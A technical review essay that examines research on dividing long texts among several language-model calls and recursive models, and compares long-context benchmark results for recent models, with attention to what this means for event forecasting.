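Xu and colleagues divide the loss in such a system into three parts. The first comes from dependence between chunks, and would remain even if every worker gave the best possible answer for its chunk and the manager combined those answers perfectly. The second comes from the actual manager's faulty merging, which causes loss even when the worker answers are perfect. The third comes from the workers' own mistakes, which should become more common as the chunks get longer.

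Let S be the ideal score, A the score with perfect workers and an ideal manager, B the score with perfect workers and the real manager, and C the score of the real system. Then

C / S = (A / S) × (B / A) × (C / B)

If the three ratios are 0.90, 0.95 and 0.80, their product is about 0.68, so the system gets 68% of the ideal score. Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum of three losses.

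The equation holds for any system, because A and B cancel out, so it explains nothing until someone measures them. Nobody can observe a perfect worker, so Xu and colleagues infer which loss dominates from how the scores change with chunk size.

To study merging, they compared the planner's prompts with simple hand-written ones. They attribute the planner's higher scores on the number task and on multiple-choice questions to merging. But the hand-written prompts told each worker to solve the original problem for its own chunk. In the example above, that loses the 7 before the manager sees anything, so part of the difference in scores must come from what the workers were told to return.

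### Six tasks at 128,000 tokens

Xu and colleagues ran six tasks on texts of 128,000 tokens, split into chunks of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. The table compares the score from reading the whole text in one call with the lowest and highest scores across the seven chunk sizes. The scores are ROUGE (word overlap with a reference summary) for summaries, F1 for the open questions, and accuracy for the other tasks.

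| Task | GPT-4o-mini, whole text | In chunks | Llama-3.1-70B, whole text | In chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up a key | 0.60 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.15 | 0.91–1.00 |
| Finding the Kth smallest or largest number | 0.11 | 0.45–0.55 | 0.09 | 0.39–0.57 |
| Open questions | 0.23 | 0.22–0.42 | 0.56 | 0.41–0.63 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 0.31 | 0.33–0.48 | 0.23 | 0.15–0.46 |
| Summaries | 0.13 | 0.08–0.15 | 0.19 | 0.16–0.28 |
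| Naming a masked character in a dialogue | 0.19 | 0.12–0.18 | 0.18 | 0.04–0.17 |

Splitting helped on the number task, where every chunk size gave much better results than reading the whole list at once. GPT-4o, a stronger model, scored 0.33 when it read the whole list, below the worst score either of these models got with chunks.

On key lookup, both models did far better when the text was split than when they were given the whole text, although Xu and colleagues describe it as a task where splitting makes little difference. Only the chunk size made little difference. GPT-4o was the one model with no room to improve, since it scored 1.00 on the whole text.

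The best scores make the results for questions and summaries look stronger than they are. On the open questions, Llama-3.1-70B beat its whole-text score at only one of the seven chunk sizes (scoring 0.63 with 16,000-token chunks) and did worse at five. Users therefore have to find a good chunk size. Xu and colleagues show that trying each size on five documents usually finds one close to the best, but for Llama's summaries the size chosen this way scored 0.24 when 0.28 was possible.

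Splitting the script did not help on the dialogue task, where the model has to identify a character whose name is missing. The clues are in how the other characters talk to and about that person, and they can be spread over many scenes. Llama's score rose from 0.04 with the smallest chunks to 0.17 with the largest, but never reached the 0.18 it got from the whole script. All these scores are low, so the models did poorly even without splitting.

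Overlapping neighbouring chunks by 1,000 tokens didn't help Llama with the dialogue. With 16,000-token chunks, it lowered Llama's score on the open questions from 0.63 to 0.54. An overlap can only help connect passages that are close together on either side of a cut.

Xu and colleagues also tried giving the model only passages selected by a search system. A keyword search raised Llama's key lookup score from 0.15 to 0.81 but lowered its score on the open questions from 0.56 to 0.14. Splitting has an advantage here because every part of the text goes to some worker, including passages that share no words with the question.

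Together, the workers process the text once, as a single call would. They can run at the same time, so the user waits about as long as it takes to process one chunk and make one short call to the manager.

### What the guarantee promises

Xu and colleagues also offer a general argument for splitting long texts. They define loss as the negative logarithm of the fraction of the ideal score that a system achieves. If a single model's loss grows faster than linearly with text length, and the split system's loss per chunk stays below some constant, then the split system has a lower loss once the text is long enough.

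The conclusion follows, but it depends mostly on the first assumption, which the paper's own data support only in part. On the number task, GPT-4o's loss was 0.46 at 32,000 tokens, 0.62 at 64,000 and 1.11 at 128,000. It less than doubled each time the length doubled, so over this range it grew more slowly than the assumption requires. By contrast, Llama-3.1-70B's loss grew by a factor of 2.6 over the last doubling in length on the same task, and by a factor of 20 on key lookup.

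The assumption also can't hold for arbitrarily long texts on a task where guessing sometimes works. With four options, random guessing scores 0.25, a loss of 1.39, and adding more text won't lower that score.

The other assumption excludes the tasks that are hardest to split. If the answer depends on comparing chunks with one another, the number of comparisons can grow as fast as the number of pairs, which is 45 for ten chunks and 4,950 for a hundred. The loss per chunk may then have no fixed upper limit as the number of chunks grows.

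Even where both assumptions hold, they guarantee only that splitting the text loses less than a single call does, and both methods could still fail. The score still shrinks exponentially when the loss grows in proportion to the text's length. If each chunk adds 0.05 to the loss, a system keeps 61% of the ideal score with 10 chunks and 0.7% with 100.

### Letting the model write the splitting program

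In this system, the program divides the text into chunks before any worker starts. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang and colleagues let the model decide how to divide the text as it goes. They store the text as a variable in a Python program and give the main model only the question, instructions for using the variable, and some facts about it, such as its length.

The main model then writes code that can print a passage, search for a word, cut the text into pieces, or run a loop that calls a language model on each piece and stores the answers in other variables. Only a shortened version of what the code prints goes back into the main model's context. The final answer can also be a variable, so it can be longer than what the model could write in one call.

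In the experiments with GPT-5, Zhang and colleagues used the cheaper GPT-5-mini for the calls made by the code. They tested the method on OOLONG and OOLONG-Pairs, the tasks whose work grows with the length of the text, and on two others. One consists of multi-hop questions about 1,000 documents, and the other of multiple-choice questions about collections of code.

| Method, with GPT-5 | Program code, 23,000–4.2 million tokens | Documents, 6–11 million | OOLONG, 131,000 | OOLONG-Pairs, 32,000 |
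|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Compaction | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Text in a variable, no sub-calls | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| With sub-calls | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Sub-calls that make sub-calls | 66.0 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |

The method keeps the text out of the main model's context and lets other calls read parts of it. The version without sub-calls does only the first, and it scored 88.0 on the document questions. Sub-calls added only 3.3 points. The single call scored zero on these questions because the documents don't fit into GPT-5's context window, so its score doesn't show how well the model reasons over long texts. OpenCode, an existing coding tool, scored higher than both versions (94.0) with the documents stored in a file.

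OOLONG does fit into the window, and on it the version without sub-calls did worse than GPT-5 alone. Ordinary code can't sort the entries by meaning. In one pair of runs with another model, Qwen3-Coder, Zhang and colleagues saw the version with sub-calls sort the entries one by one, while the version without them matched keywords instead. The gain from 44.0 to 56.0 is only a little larger than its standard error of about ten points, though, because there were just 50 questions.

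The gain on OOLONG-Pairs is far too large to be chance, even with only 20 questions. Much of it probably comes from having the program do the counting. The model has to make only one judgement per entry, and a loop can then check every pair exactly and save the matches in a variable, so the model never has to write out a very long list.

Sub-calls can also lower scores. Qwen3-Coder scored 66.0 on the program-code questions without them, 56.0 with them, and 44.0 when sub-calls could make further sub-calls to a depth of three. The scores are all even, which suggests a set of 50 questions, so the first drop is about five questions. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline at greater depths to syntax errors in the model's code, which can recur at each further level of calls. They also had to warn Qwen3-Coder against making too many calls, because it otherwise made thousands for simple tasks.

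How the model divides the problem matters even when the input is short. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the same tools for LongCoT-mini, a set of problems made of many sub-problems that depend on one another. Its overall score rose from 38.7% to 50.6% and its chess score rose from 36.6% to 93.0%, but its mathematics score fell from 26.0% to 5.6% and its computer science score fell from 40.4% to 11.0%. When the prompt also explained how to divide such problems, the model scored higher in every subject than it had with a single call, and its overall score reached 65.6%.

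### Compaction and cost

The usual way to handle a text that doesn't fit in a model's context is compaction. The model summarises what it has read whenever its context fills up, then continues from the summary. Compaction raised GPT-5's score on the document questions from 0.0 to 70.5, well below the 88.0 it reached by searching the stored text. Each summary has to leave out details before it is clear which ones later steps will need.

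Compaction scored about the same as a single call on OOLONG and OOLONG-Pairs. Zhang and colleagues argue that summaries lose too much when a task needs nearly every line. That is plausible, but these texts fill at most half of GPT-5's window, so the model may never have had to summarise anything. The two methods' nearly identical costs ($0.13 and $0.14 per question on OOLONG) also suggest that no summarising took place.

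The recursive method with sub-calls cost an average of $0.43 per question on OOLONG, about three times as much as a single call, and $0.33 on OOLONG-Pairs, about twice as much. On the document questions it averaged $0.99, compared with $0.57 for compaction and $0.44 for the version without sub-calls. Costs varied widely, and a few runs in which the model kept searching made up much of the total. The median recursive run was cheaper than the median single call. The costs also depend on the choice of helper model, because compaction used GPT-5-nano, which is smaller than the model that handled the sub-calls.

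*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) repeated part of the experiment with two open models, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek v3.2, using 20 questions per condition and texts of at most 65,536 tokens. On OOLONG, Kimi K2 scored 86.6 in a single call, 60.0 with sub-calls and 55.0 with a second level of sub-calls. Some of its wrong outputs came from trivial mistakes rather than poor reasoning, such as returning a line of Python that would print the answer instead of the answer itself.

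DeepSeek's score rose from 0.0 to 42.1, but the gain can't show that the recursive method improved its reasoning. Wang explains in an appendix that, in the run that scored zero, the model had found the answers but written long explanations instead of using the required format.

Both models found a hidden number every time in a single call. With sub-calls, DeepSeek's score fell to 85% and its average time rose from 3.6 to 89.3 seconds. With the second level of sub-calls, it scored 70% and took an average of 344.5 seconds. In one case it answered with the "magic numbers" of nuclear physics, apparently without using the text. The printed question asks for the magic numbers "for unknown", which looks like a blank the software failed to fill in, so the wording may be partly responsible. Still, a model that can already find the evidence in one call has little to gain from a more complicated procedure.

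### What recursion can do in principle

Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) studied recursion mathematically in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*. In their version, a model can pause, give a sub-problem to a fresh copy of itself, and receive only the answer. The copy can do the same, to any depth. They asked which problems such a model could solve if no single context could hold more than S tokens.

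A model that writes all its reasoning in one sequence runs out of room after at most S steps. If it can instead call copies of itself recursively, without limit, it can solve any problem that a conventional computer solves in a number of steps exponential in S. Each call needs only the problem and the number of the step it is working on, not a transcript of the earlier steps, because it can call another copy to work out any earlier result. Numbering a million steps takes about 20 binary digits.

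Recursion saves context but can require a huge number of calls, because separate copies of the model may work out the same earlier result again and again. With any fixed limit on its depth, recursion can solve only the problems that an ideal system could solve by summarising its own work as it goes.

These theorems show that a way of dividing the problem exists, but not that a language model will find it or carry it out without mistakes. They also apply to the model's working notes, not to the length of the record. Yang and colleagues point out that recursion doesn't shorten the input a call has to read. For a long event history, any reduction in what a call reads has to come from storing the text outside the context, as Zhang and colleagues do.

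In one experiment, three small models of identical size trained on the same searches through positions in Go, played on a 4 × 4 board. The recursive model correctly reproduced 38.5% of searches longer than any in training, compared with 1.0% for a model that kept the whole search in one sequence and 5.6% for one that could erase old steps.

### Why isolation helped on longer problems

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, examines why a fresh context helps, apart from being shorter. The researchers trained small models to evaluate expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit at each step. Doubling 2 gives 4, squaring 4 gives 16, which becomes 6, and adding 1 gives 7. One model's context contained the written record of every step, while the other's contained only the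 current sub-problem.

Both were almost perfect on problems like those in training, where the records had up to 595 tokens. The difference appeared on longer ones:

| Length of the record, relative to the longest in training | Full record visible | Only the current sub-problem visible |
|---|---|---|
| Half to equal | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 times | 79.0% | 99.3% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 times | 24.5% | 99.3% |
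| 2 to 2.5 times | 10.6% | 98.6% |
| More than 5 times | 9.7% | 76.4% |

There are only ten possible digits, so the model with the full record was close to guessing on the longest problems. Yang and colleagues suspected that it had learned shortcuts, and tested this by planting some. In one set of training problems, a number deep in the record always equalled the final answer. In the test, this no longer held, and the model with the full record got 7.0% right and gave the planted number in 92.7% of cases. The other model, whose input didn't include that number, got 87.3% right.

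This benefit of splitting doesn't depend on how much a model can read, because material that a call never receives can't mislead it. But the experiment had ideal conditions. Every sub-problem contained everything its answer depended on, and the training data showed the model exactly where to divide the text. In the Germany example, a call that receives the war report without Germany's condemnation of Russia can't take the shortcut, but nothing in its input suggests that the report is relevant either.

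### One agent or several

Researchers often call each cooperating call an agent. In *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models*, Steele and Katz (2026) compared one agent with three as the number of hops grew. The task was to guess a secret string built from facts about an invented person or company, such as a relative's name from one document and their year of birth from another. Llama-3 8B alone succeeded in 80% of trials with two hops and in none with four, while the three-agent version succeeded in 60 to 100% at every number of hops.

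Each model had only 15 trials of this kind for each method, or about five per number of hops, so 80% probably means four out of five. The reported significance tests don't fit these counts. For the larger model, Mixtral, the paper gives a p-value of 0.014 for the difference between 40.0% and 53.3%. Those percentages are six and eight successes out of 15, which should give a p-value of about 0.7.

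The three agents also didn't divide the text. One extracted facts from all the documents, another proposed how the string might be built, and the last produced guesses. If the guesses failed, the second agent received them as feedback and tried again. Without this feedback, Mixtral's three-agent version scored 33.3%, below the single agent, so the advantage may have come from the feedback rather than from having several agents.

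Several agents usually write more reasoning than one, which can make them look better than they are. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) controls for this by giving single agents and multi-agent systems the same total number of reasoning tokens. Across several model families, the single agent did as well or better on multi-hop questions. The paper attributes this to agents losing information when they pass results to one another, whereas a single agent keeps everything in one context.

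### Links between chunks

How much information the calls must exchange depends on the task. *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2025) analyses this mathematically for idealised models, called agents, that each hold one part of a text. To look up a key, every agent checks its own part and the one that finds the key reports the answer, so the amount of communication stays the same however many agents there are.

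Other tasks need one short message from each agent. To find out whether 11100100 contains an even number of ones, four agents can each count the ones in two digits and report whether the count is odd or even. Two report odd, so the total is even. Splitting also saves time here, because the agents count at the same time.

The communication needed to follow a chain of k hops grows in proportion to k, and in the worst case splitting the text saves no time. Suppose the question asks for the friend of somebody's boss, and the two facts are in different agents' parts of the text. The manager has to send all the agents a query for the boss's name, wait for the answer, and then send a second query for that person's friend. The agent whose text mentions the friendship can't contribute earlier, because it doesn't yet have the boss's name.

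A single round of workers and a manager will therefore usually miss a chain unless all its facts fall into the same chunk. If a program cuts a text into n equal chunks and the k facts of a chain lie at random places, the probability that they all fall into one chunk is about 1 / n^(k − 1). With eight chunks, that is 12.5% for two facts and 1.6% for three. In real documents, related facts are often close together, so the true probabilities may be higher.

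Xu and colleagues found that a single round can help with open questions, including some they describe as multi-hop. Such questions may name enough people and events for each worker to identify the relevant evidence in its part of the text, and Tao and colleagues found that many supposedly multi-hop questions can be answered without all their hops. The recursive method can handle chains that a single round can't, because the main model can search the stored text again each time it finds a new name. It scored high on the document questions even without sub-calls, which suggests that being able to search the text again mattered more there than dividing the reading.

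In the Germany example, a single round would probably miss Ukraine. The worker with the newest events could report that Germany condemned Russia, but the worker with the war report would find no mention of Germany in its chunk. A second round with a question about Russia would find Ukraine, as one-hop-per-call methods do. The workers could also read in turn from the newest chunk to the oldest, passing notes along, which suits chains like this one that run backward in time.

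The notes would have to include every partner whose later links might matter, possibly hundreds of names after two hops. To keep the notes short, a worker has to drop most of these names before finding that Russia is the one that leads to the answer.

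## The same failures outside forecasting, and how current models fare

Company documents, chat histories and AI agents' logs of their own actions keep growing, as event histories do, and most of what they contain is irrelevant to any one question. Models also lose accuracy on these records as they get longer. On some tasks, newer models lose far less accuracy than the models in most of the experiments so far, but their scores still drop when they have to follow links through a very long text.

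### Questions about sets of documents

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) tested 35 models that anyone can download. A program filled a database with invented entities and facts, then used templates to write documents containing them. The database held the right answer to every question, so the program could score the models without human or AI judges. Because the facts were invented, no model could have learned them in training.

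About a third of the overall score comes from questions about one fact in one document. Another third comes from questions that require combining several documents, for example by counting, adding up, comparing or following a chain of facts. The remaining questions have no answer, because they ask about an entity that appears in none of the documents or a detail that a document leaves out, so any specific answer a model gives to them is invented.

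All 35 models answered questions about 32,000 tokens of documents, and 26 of them also did so with 128,000 tokens. With the longer set, 25 of the 26 scored lower. The exception, Llama 3.2 1B, rose from 24.8% to 28.6%, but it got most questions wrong at both lengths. The median loss was 10.4 points. GLM 4.7 lost the least of the models that declined (3.2 points), and Llama 3.3 70B lost the most (28.3):

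| Model | Score, 32,000 tokens | Score, 128,000 tokens | Invented answers, 32,000 | Invented answers, 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.7 | 86.4% | 83.2% | 17.6% | 10.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 95.5% | 90.5% | 6.4% | 7.7% |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 92.5% | 72.0% | 3.4% | 12.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 84.8% | 58.3% | 26.5% | 30.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.6% | 38.4% | 41.7% | 53.9% |

These scores are slightly inflated, because Roig ran each model at four temperature settings, which control how random the choice of each token is, and the table uses whichever setting gave the best overall score at each length. But most of the declines are far too large to be noise, since running the same model on a different make of chip usually changed its score by less than a point.

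A model's score on the shorter set poorly predicted its score on the longer one. GLM 4.7 and Llama 3.1 405B were less than two points apart at 32,000 tokens and 25 points apart at 128,000. Larger models didn't always score higher on the longer set. Llama 3.1 405B scored 58.3%, slightly below the 59.6% of a Qwen3 model with about a hundredth as many parameters.

### Where the lost points come from

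Nineteen of the 26 models invented more answers at 128,000 tokens than at 32,000, but this explains little of the decline in scores, contrary to Roig's conclusion that it drives much of it. Unanswerable questions make up about a third of the score, so three extra points of invented answers lower the overall score by only one point. The rate of invented answers rose by 2.1 points on average, which accounts for 0.7 of the average 12.4-point loss. Even for Llama 3.3 70B, it accounts for about 4 of the 28 points lost. Nearly all the rest of the decline must come from questions that the documents did answer.

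Roig's results for Qwen3 Coder 480B, which also answered questions about 200,000 tokens, allow a full breakdown:

| Kind of question | 32,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact in one document, correct | 92.9% | 81.7% | −11.2 |
| Several documents combined, correct | 93.1% | 60.7% | −32.4 |
| No answer exists, answer invented | 12.2% | 27.6% | +15.4 |

More than half of this model's loss came from questions that combine documents. A longer set contains more documents, so questions that involve counting or adding up may also take more work, as in the OOLONG tests. The score for questions that combine documents therefore doesn't isolate the effect of length. It also doesn't show how the model did on chains of facts, because Roig gives one score for all of these questions.

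The single-document questions are a cleaner test because the evidence stays the same size. But the added documents come from the same templates, so the model has to find the right document among more that look like it.

Unanswerable questions are also difficult because no single passage shows that an entity is missing, so a model can establish this only by checking the whole input. Chroma cites a related test, AbsenceBench, in which models must detect missing text, and reports that performance on it also falls as the input grows.

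Finding facts and not inventing them seem to be largely separate abilities. At 32,000 tokens, GLM 4.5 Air answered 91.5% of single-document questions correctly and Llama 3.1 70B answered 90.2%, each at its best settings. But GLM 4.5 Air invented answers to 3.4% of the unanswerable questions, and Llama 3.1 70B to 49.5%. A test that only measures whether a model can find a hidden fact would not show this difference.

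### Steady declines and sudden ones

Eleven models took the test at all three lengths, and the way they declined differed a lot. The last two columns of this table give the points lost per 10,000 added tokens:

| Model | 32,000 | 128,000 | 200,000 | Loss rate up to 128,000 | Loss rate after 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B | 93.9% | 87.9% | 82.7% | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 90.2% | 79.9% | 69.9% | 1.1 | 1.4 |
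| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.5% | 63.9% | 61.6% | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| GLM 4.7 | 86.4% | 83.2% | 57.1% | 0.3 | 3.6 |
| GLM 4.6 | 93.3% | 85.8% | 37.7% | 0.8 | 6.7 |

The two Qwen models declined at a fairly steady rate, while Llama 4 Maverick had lost most of its points by 128,000 tokens. GLM 4.6 came closest to a sudden drop, losing 7 points over the first 96,000 added tokens and 48 over the next 72,000, although it officially supports texts of that length. With only three lengths tested, we can't tell whether it failed suddenly at a particular length or declined quickly throughout those last 72,000 tokens.

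GLM 4.6 invented answers to 71.6% of the unanswerable questions at 200,000 tokens, up from 7.0% at 32,000. This increase accounts for about 22 of the 56 points it lost in total.

Another possible cause is that models sometimes get stuck repeating the same text until they run out of room. Roig found this much more often in long contexts, especially at a temperature of zero, where the model always picks the most probable next token. At 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B did it on 14.1% of questions at a temperature of zero, but only 2.1% at a temperature of one. GLM 4.6's rate at 200,000 tokens never exceeded 4.6%, so repetition can't explain its collapse.

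The software that runs GLM 4.6 might be partly responsible for its collapse. Roig suspects that different software versions distorted another result, in which DeepSeek V3.1 invented 14.4% of answers on one type of chip and 6 to 8% on another. It would be worth repeating the GLM test with other software before attributing the collapse to the model itself.

Differences in training seem a more likely reason that Qwen3 Next and Qwen3 30B-A3B held up well than the one Roig suggests, which is that they use only a small part of their parameters (3 billion) for each token. Qwen3 Coder 30B-A3B has the same total size as Qwen3 30B-A3B and uses just as few parameters per token, but it lost 20.8 points between 32,000 and 200,000 tokens, while Qwen3 30B-A3B lost 12.5.

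### Questions about a long chat history

Chroma tested models on LongMemEval, a dataset of questions about chats between a user and an assistant. It used questions that ask for a fact that changed during the chats, require reasoning about time, or require combining facts from separate conversations. Chroma removed 38 questions that were too ambiguous or had no answer, leaving 306.

Chroma asked each question twice, once with the full chat history (about 113,000 tokens on average) and once with only the relevant parts (about 300 tokens). All the models did much better with the short version. Chroma gives the scores only in charts, so the comparison between model families is clearer than the size of the gaps.

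Claude models had the largest gap, mostly because they often replied that they couldn't answer. For example, when asked how many days passed between a gardening workshop and the day the user planted tomato saplings, Claude Sonnet 4 without extended reasoning replied that the chat history did not give the dates, although it did. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 declined to answer so often that they scored below older Claude models on the full histories.

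The GPT, Gemini and Qwen models also did worse with the full history. Reasoning at length before answering improved results in both versions for the models that could do it, but did not close the gap.

A model that often replies that the information is missing will do well on Roig's unanswerable questions and badly on Chroma's, all of which have answers. If a long record makes a model uncertain, its training may determine whether it invents an answer or declines to give one. Declining is probably less harmful to most users, but Chroma's test counts it as a failure.

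The gap between the two versions also indicates how much a model could gain from selecting evidence first. The short version contains what a nearly perfect selection step would produce, because it was built from the dataset's own labels for the relevant passages, with some corrections by hand. A model that had to find those passages in 113,000 tokens would miss some, so it would probably recover only part of the gap. The comparison can't show why the full history is harder, because the short version removes tokens, distractors and distance all at once.

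Without extended reasoning, models generally did worst on questions about time, but with it they did worst on questions that combine several conversations. The order was the same for the short and full versions, so questions about time must be difficult even without the long history. Writing out the steps probably helps models calculate from dates, but it can't make up for a missing fact from another conversation.

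### Code and the logs of agents

Later lines of code can change values set by earlier ones, so a model has to track the current state. Chroma describes a test called Latent List, in which a model works out the result of a fixed number of Python operations on a list, with filler between them. Filler that changed the list and then undid the change lowered scores more than filler that only printed text. If one line adds 5 to the list and the next removes it, the result stays the same, but the model has to process both lines to determine that.

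Event records contain similar pairs, such as a government imposing sanctions and later lifting them. A list of past events gives both equal space, even though the second may cancel most of what the first implies.

Real code adds length and links between files. Bansal and colleagues tested a small model at finding bugs, and it lost most of its accuracy within 10,000 tokens.

An agent's log grows with every action, and the model usually receives the whole log again each time it chooses the next action. If each action adds 5,000 tokens, the log contains a million tokens after 200 actions, and the model has processed about 100 million in total. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* shows 28.3 billion input tokens and 275 million output tokens across nine evaluations, several of which involve agents. That is about 103 input tokens for each output token.

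Caching makes this repeated reading affordable, though it doesn't make the model more accurate on a million tokens. A provider can store its processing of a text and charge less when the same text is sent again. Artificial Analysis lists a price of $8 per million input tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, with a 98% discount for cached text. With that discount, input for four sub-questions about the same million tokens would cost about $8.50 instead of $32, excluding any storage fee. This removes much of the cost objection to methods such as InfoQA, which send the full text with every sub-question, as long as the prompt puts the text before the question.

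Published evidence on how current agents handle very long logs is less precise. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1 and 5.2, as staying focused over millions of tokens in long tasks and improving its work with its own notes. The model accepts only a million tokens at once, so it cannot hold all of such a record in context. The notes then serve the same purpose as the results that InfoQA writes into its next question.

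Anthropic also reports that Fable 5 finished the video game Pokémon FireRed using only screenshots, while earlier Claude models struggled even with maps and other aids. Finishing the game takes many actions, but Anthropic presents the result as evidence of better vision, and the result doesn't show how much better the model handles a long log.

### Newer models at up to a million tokens

Two tests give clearer figures for recent models. In MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution), a long conversation contains several nearly identical requests, such as requests for a poem on the same subject. The model has to reproduce the reply to one of them, such as the third. It has to tell similar passages apart and keep track of their order, but not draw conclusions from them.

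GraphWalks tests multi-hop reasoning over a list of links between nodes, which are named with random codes. In the harder version, the model does a breadth-first search, finding every node that a starting node links to, then every node that those link to, and so on for a given number of steps. If A links to B and C, B links to D, and C links to E, then two steps from A lead to D and E. This is the same operation as collecting a second-order history.

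Küstür (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra güvenlik testinde yüzde 100 yaptı, OpenAI yeni bir eşiği aştı*, reports OpenAI's MRCR results for texts with eight similar requests. The website Agentpedia gives Anthropic's GraphWalks results for Claude Mythos 5, which belongs to the same class of models as Fable 5, and for the older Claude Opus 4.8:

| Test | Model | Shorter texts | Longer texts |
|---|---|---|---|
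| MRCR (256,000–512,000 and 512,000–1 million tokens) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5 | 73.8 |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 100 | 96.3 |
| GraphWalks, breadth-first (256,000 and 1 million tokens) | Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9 | 68.1 |
| | Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1 | 79.4 |

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI announced in September 2026, made no errors on texts of up to 512,000 tokens. On the longest texts, it scored 3.7 points below perfect, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 26.2 points below. Older results on finding a passage among similar ones don't apply to this model. GPT-3.5-Turbo often failed with thirty short passages, while GPT-6 Astra can pick out one of eight nearly identical requests in a text a hundred times as long.

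Breadth-first search is still difficult at a million tokens. Mythos 5 lost 11.7 points between the two lengths, and Opus 4.8 lost 17.8. An easier, one-hop version at a million tokens asks only which nodes link directly to a given one. Opus 4.8 scored 83.3 on this version, and Mythos 5 scored 97.5, which was 18 points higher than its score on breadth-first search with texts of about the same length.

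Wan and colleagues also found that models do worst when a question needs many hops and the input is long, but their models already failed almost all four-hop questions at 10,000 tokens. The two tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but the old figures can't be used to predict where a current model will start to fail.

As Chroma points out, longer texts in GraphWalks also contain larger graphs, which makes the search itself harder, so length alone doesn't explain the fall in scores. A short program could do the search without mistakes, because each link has the same format. The scores therefore measure what a model can do by reading alone, and an agent that can write and run code might do much better.

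Several recent models still struggle with short or medium texts when a question is buried among other unanswered ones, or when they face the false paths in REALHOP, so the breadth-first results don't show that every recent model handles such texts reliably. A model can be very good at finding one of eight requests and still follow a plausible path to the wrong answer.

General rankings are little help in choosing a model for long records. Artificial Analysis ranks Fable 5.2 first among 74 models on its index, but the index's nine evaluations don't include MRCR, GraphWalks or OOLONG. A high average across those nine doesn't show how well the model would follow a chain of facts hidden in a full context.

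Developers still divide work among several calls, even with models that accept a million tokens. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, Agentpedia reports a score of 93.3% for a system of several Mythos 5 agents. Parallel sub-agents gave the best result among the arrangements Anthropic tested. But parallel agents can also carry out more searches, so the result doesn't show that smaller contexts were responsible.

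### How forecasting differs

These records share several features with an event history, though none of them shares all of them:

| Record | Similar entries | Dates or order | Links between entries | Is the answer in the record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roig's documents | Yes | In some questions | In some questions | Yes, unless the question is unanswerable |
| LongMemEval chats | Sometimes | In many questions | In some questions | Yes, or it follows from facts there |
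| MRCR conversations | Yes | Order only | No | Yes |
| GraphWalks lists | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Event forecasting | Yes | Yes | Yes | The name often is, but not the event |

GraphWalks is the closest match for finding chains, and Mythos 5 could probably list most of Germany's second-order events from a far longer record than the ones Xia and colleagues used. But a correct GraphWalks answer lists every node at the end of the search, while a forecaster has to choose among them, and no link in the record is labelled as the one that leads to the answer. A model that searched better would find more complete chains but would still have to decide which one to trust.

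The choice often depends on knowledge from outside the record. NoLiMa, a test that Chroma describes, comes somewhat closer to this. One of its questions is which character has been to Helsinki, and the evidence is that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, so the model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki. According to Chroma, 72.4% of the question and evidence pairs require outside knowledge, and performance drops significantly as the context grows. However, the link between condemning Russia and supporting Ukraine is only a tendency, not a fact like the museum's location.

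Forecasting also differs from most of the document and chat tests, where the experimenter includes the evidence from the start, so extra text can only lower the score or leave it unchanged. In forecasting, an extra event may bring in the correct name, which may be why accuracy rose with longer lists in some tests.

Forecasters can't decline to answer the way Claude models did with the chat histories, because an empty list scores zero under Xia and colleagues' scoring. Roig counts any specific answer as invented if the documents don't support it, but every forecast is about an event that isn't in the record. Training a model to stick closely to its documents could make it worse at forecasting, particularly when the correct answer is an entity that never appears in the history it receives.

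A forecasting prompt would also be hard to cut down to a short version like Chroma's 300-token one. If someone who knew the outcome picked the past events that seem to have led to it, the selection itself could give the answer away. For a fair version, someone would have to choose the events before the outcome was known, and that person could miss the right ones for the same reasons a model does.
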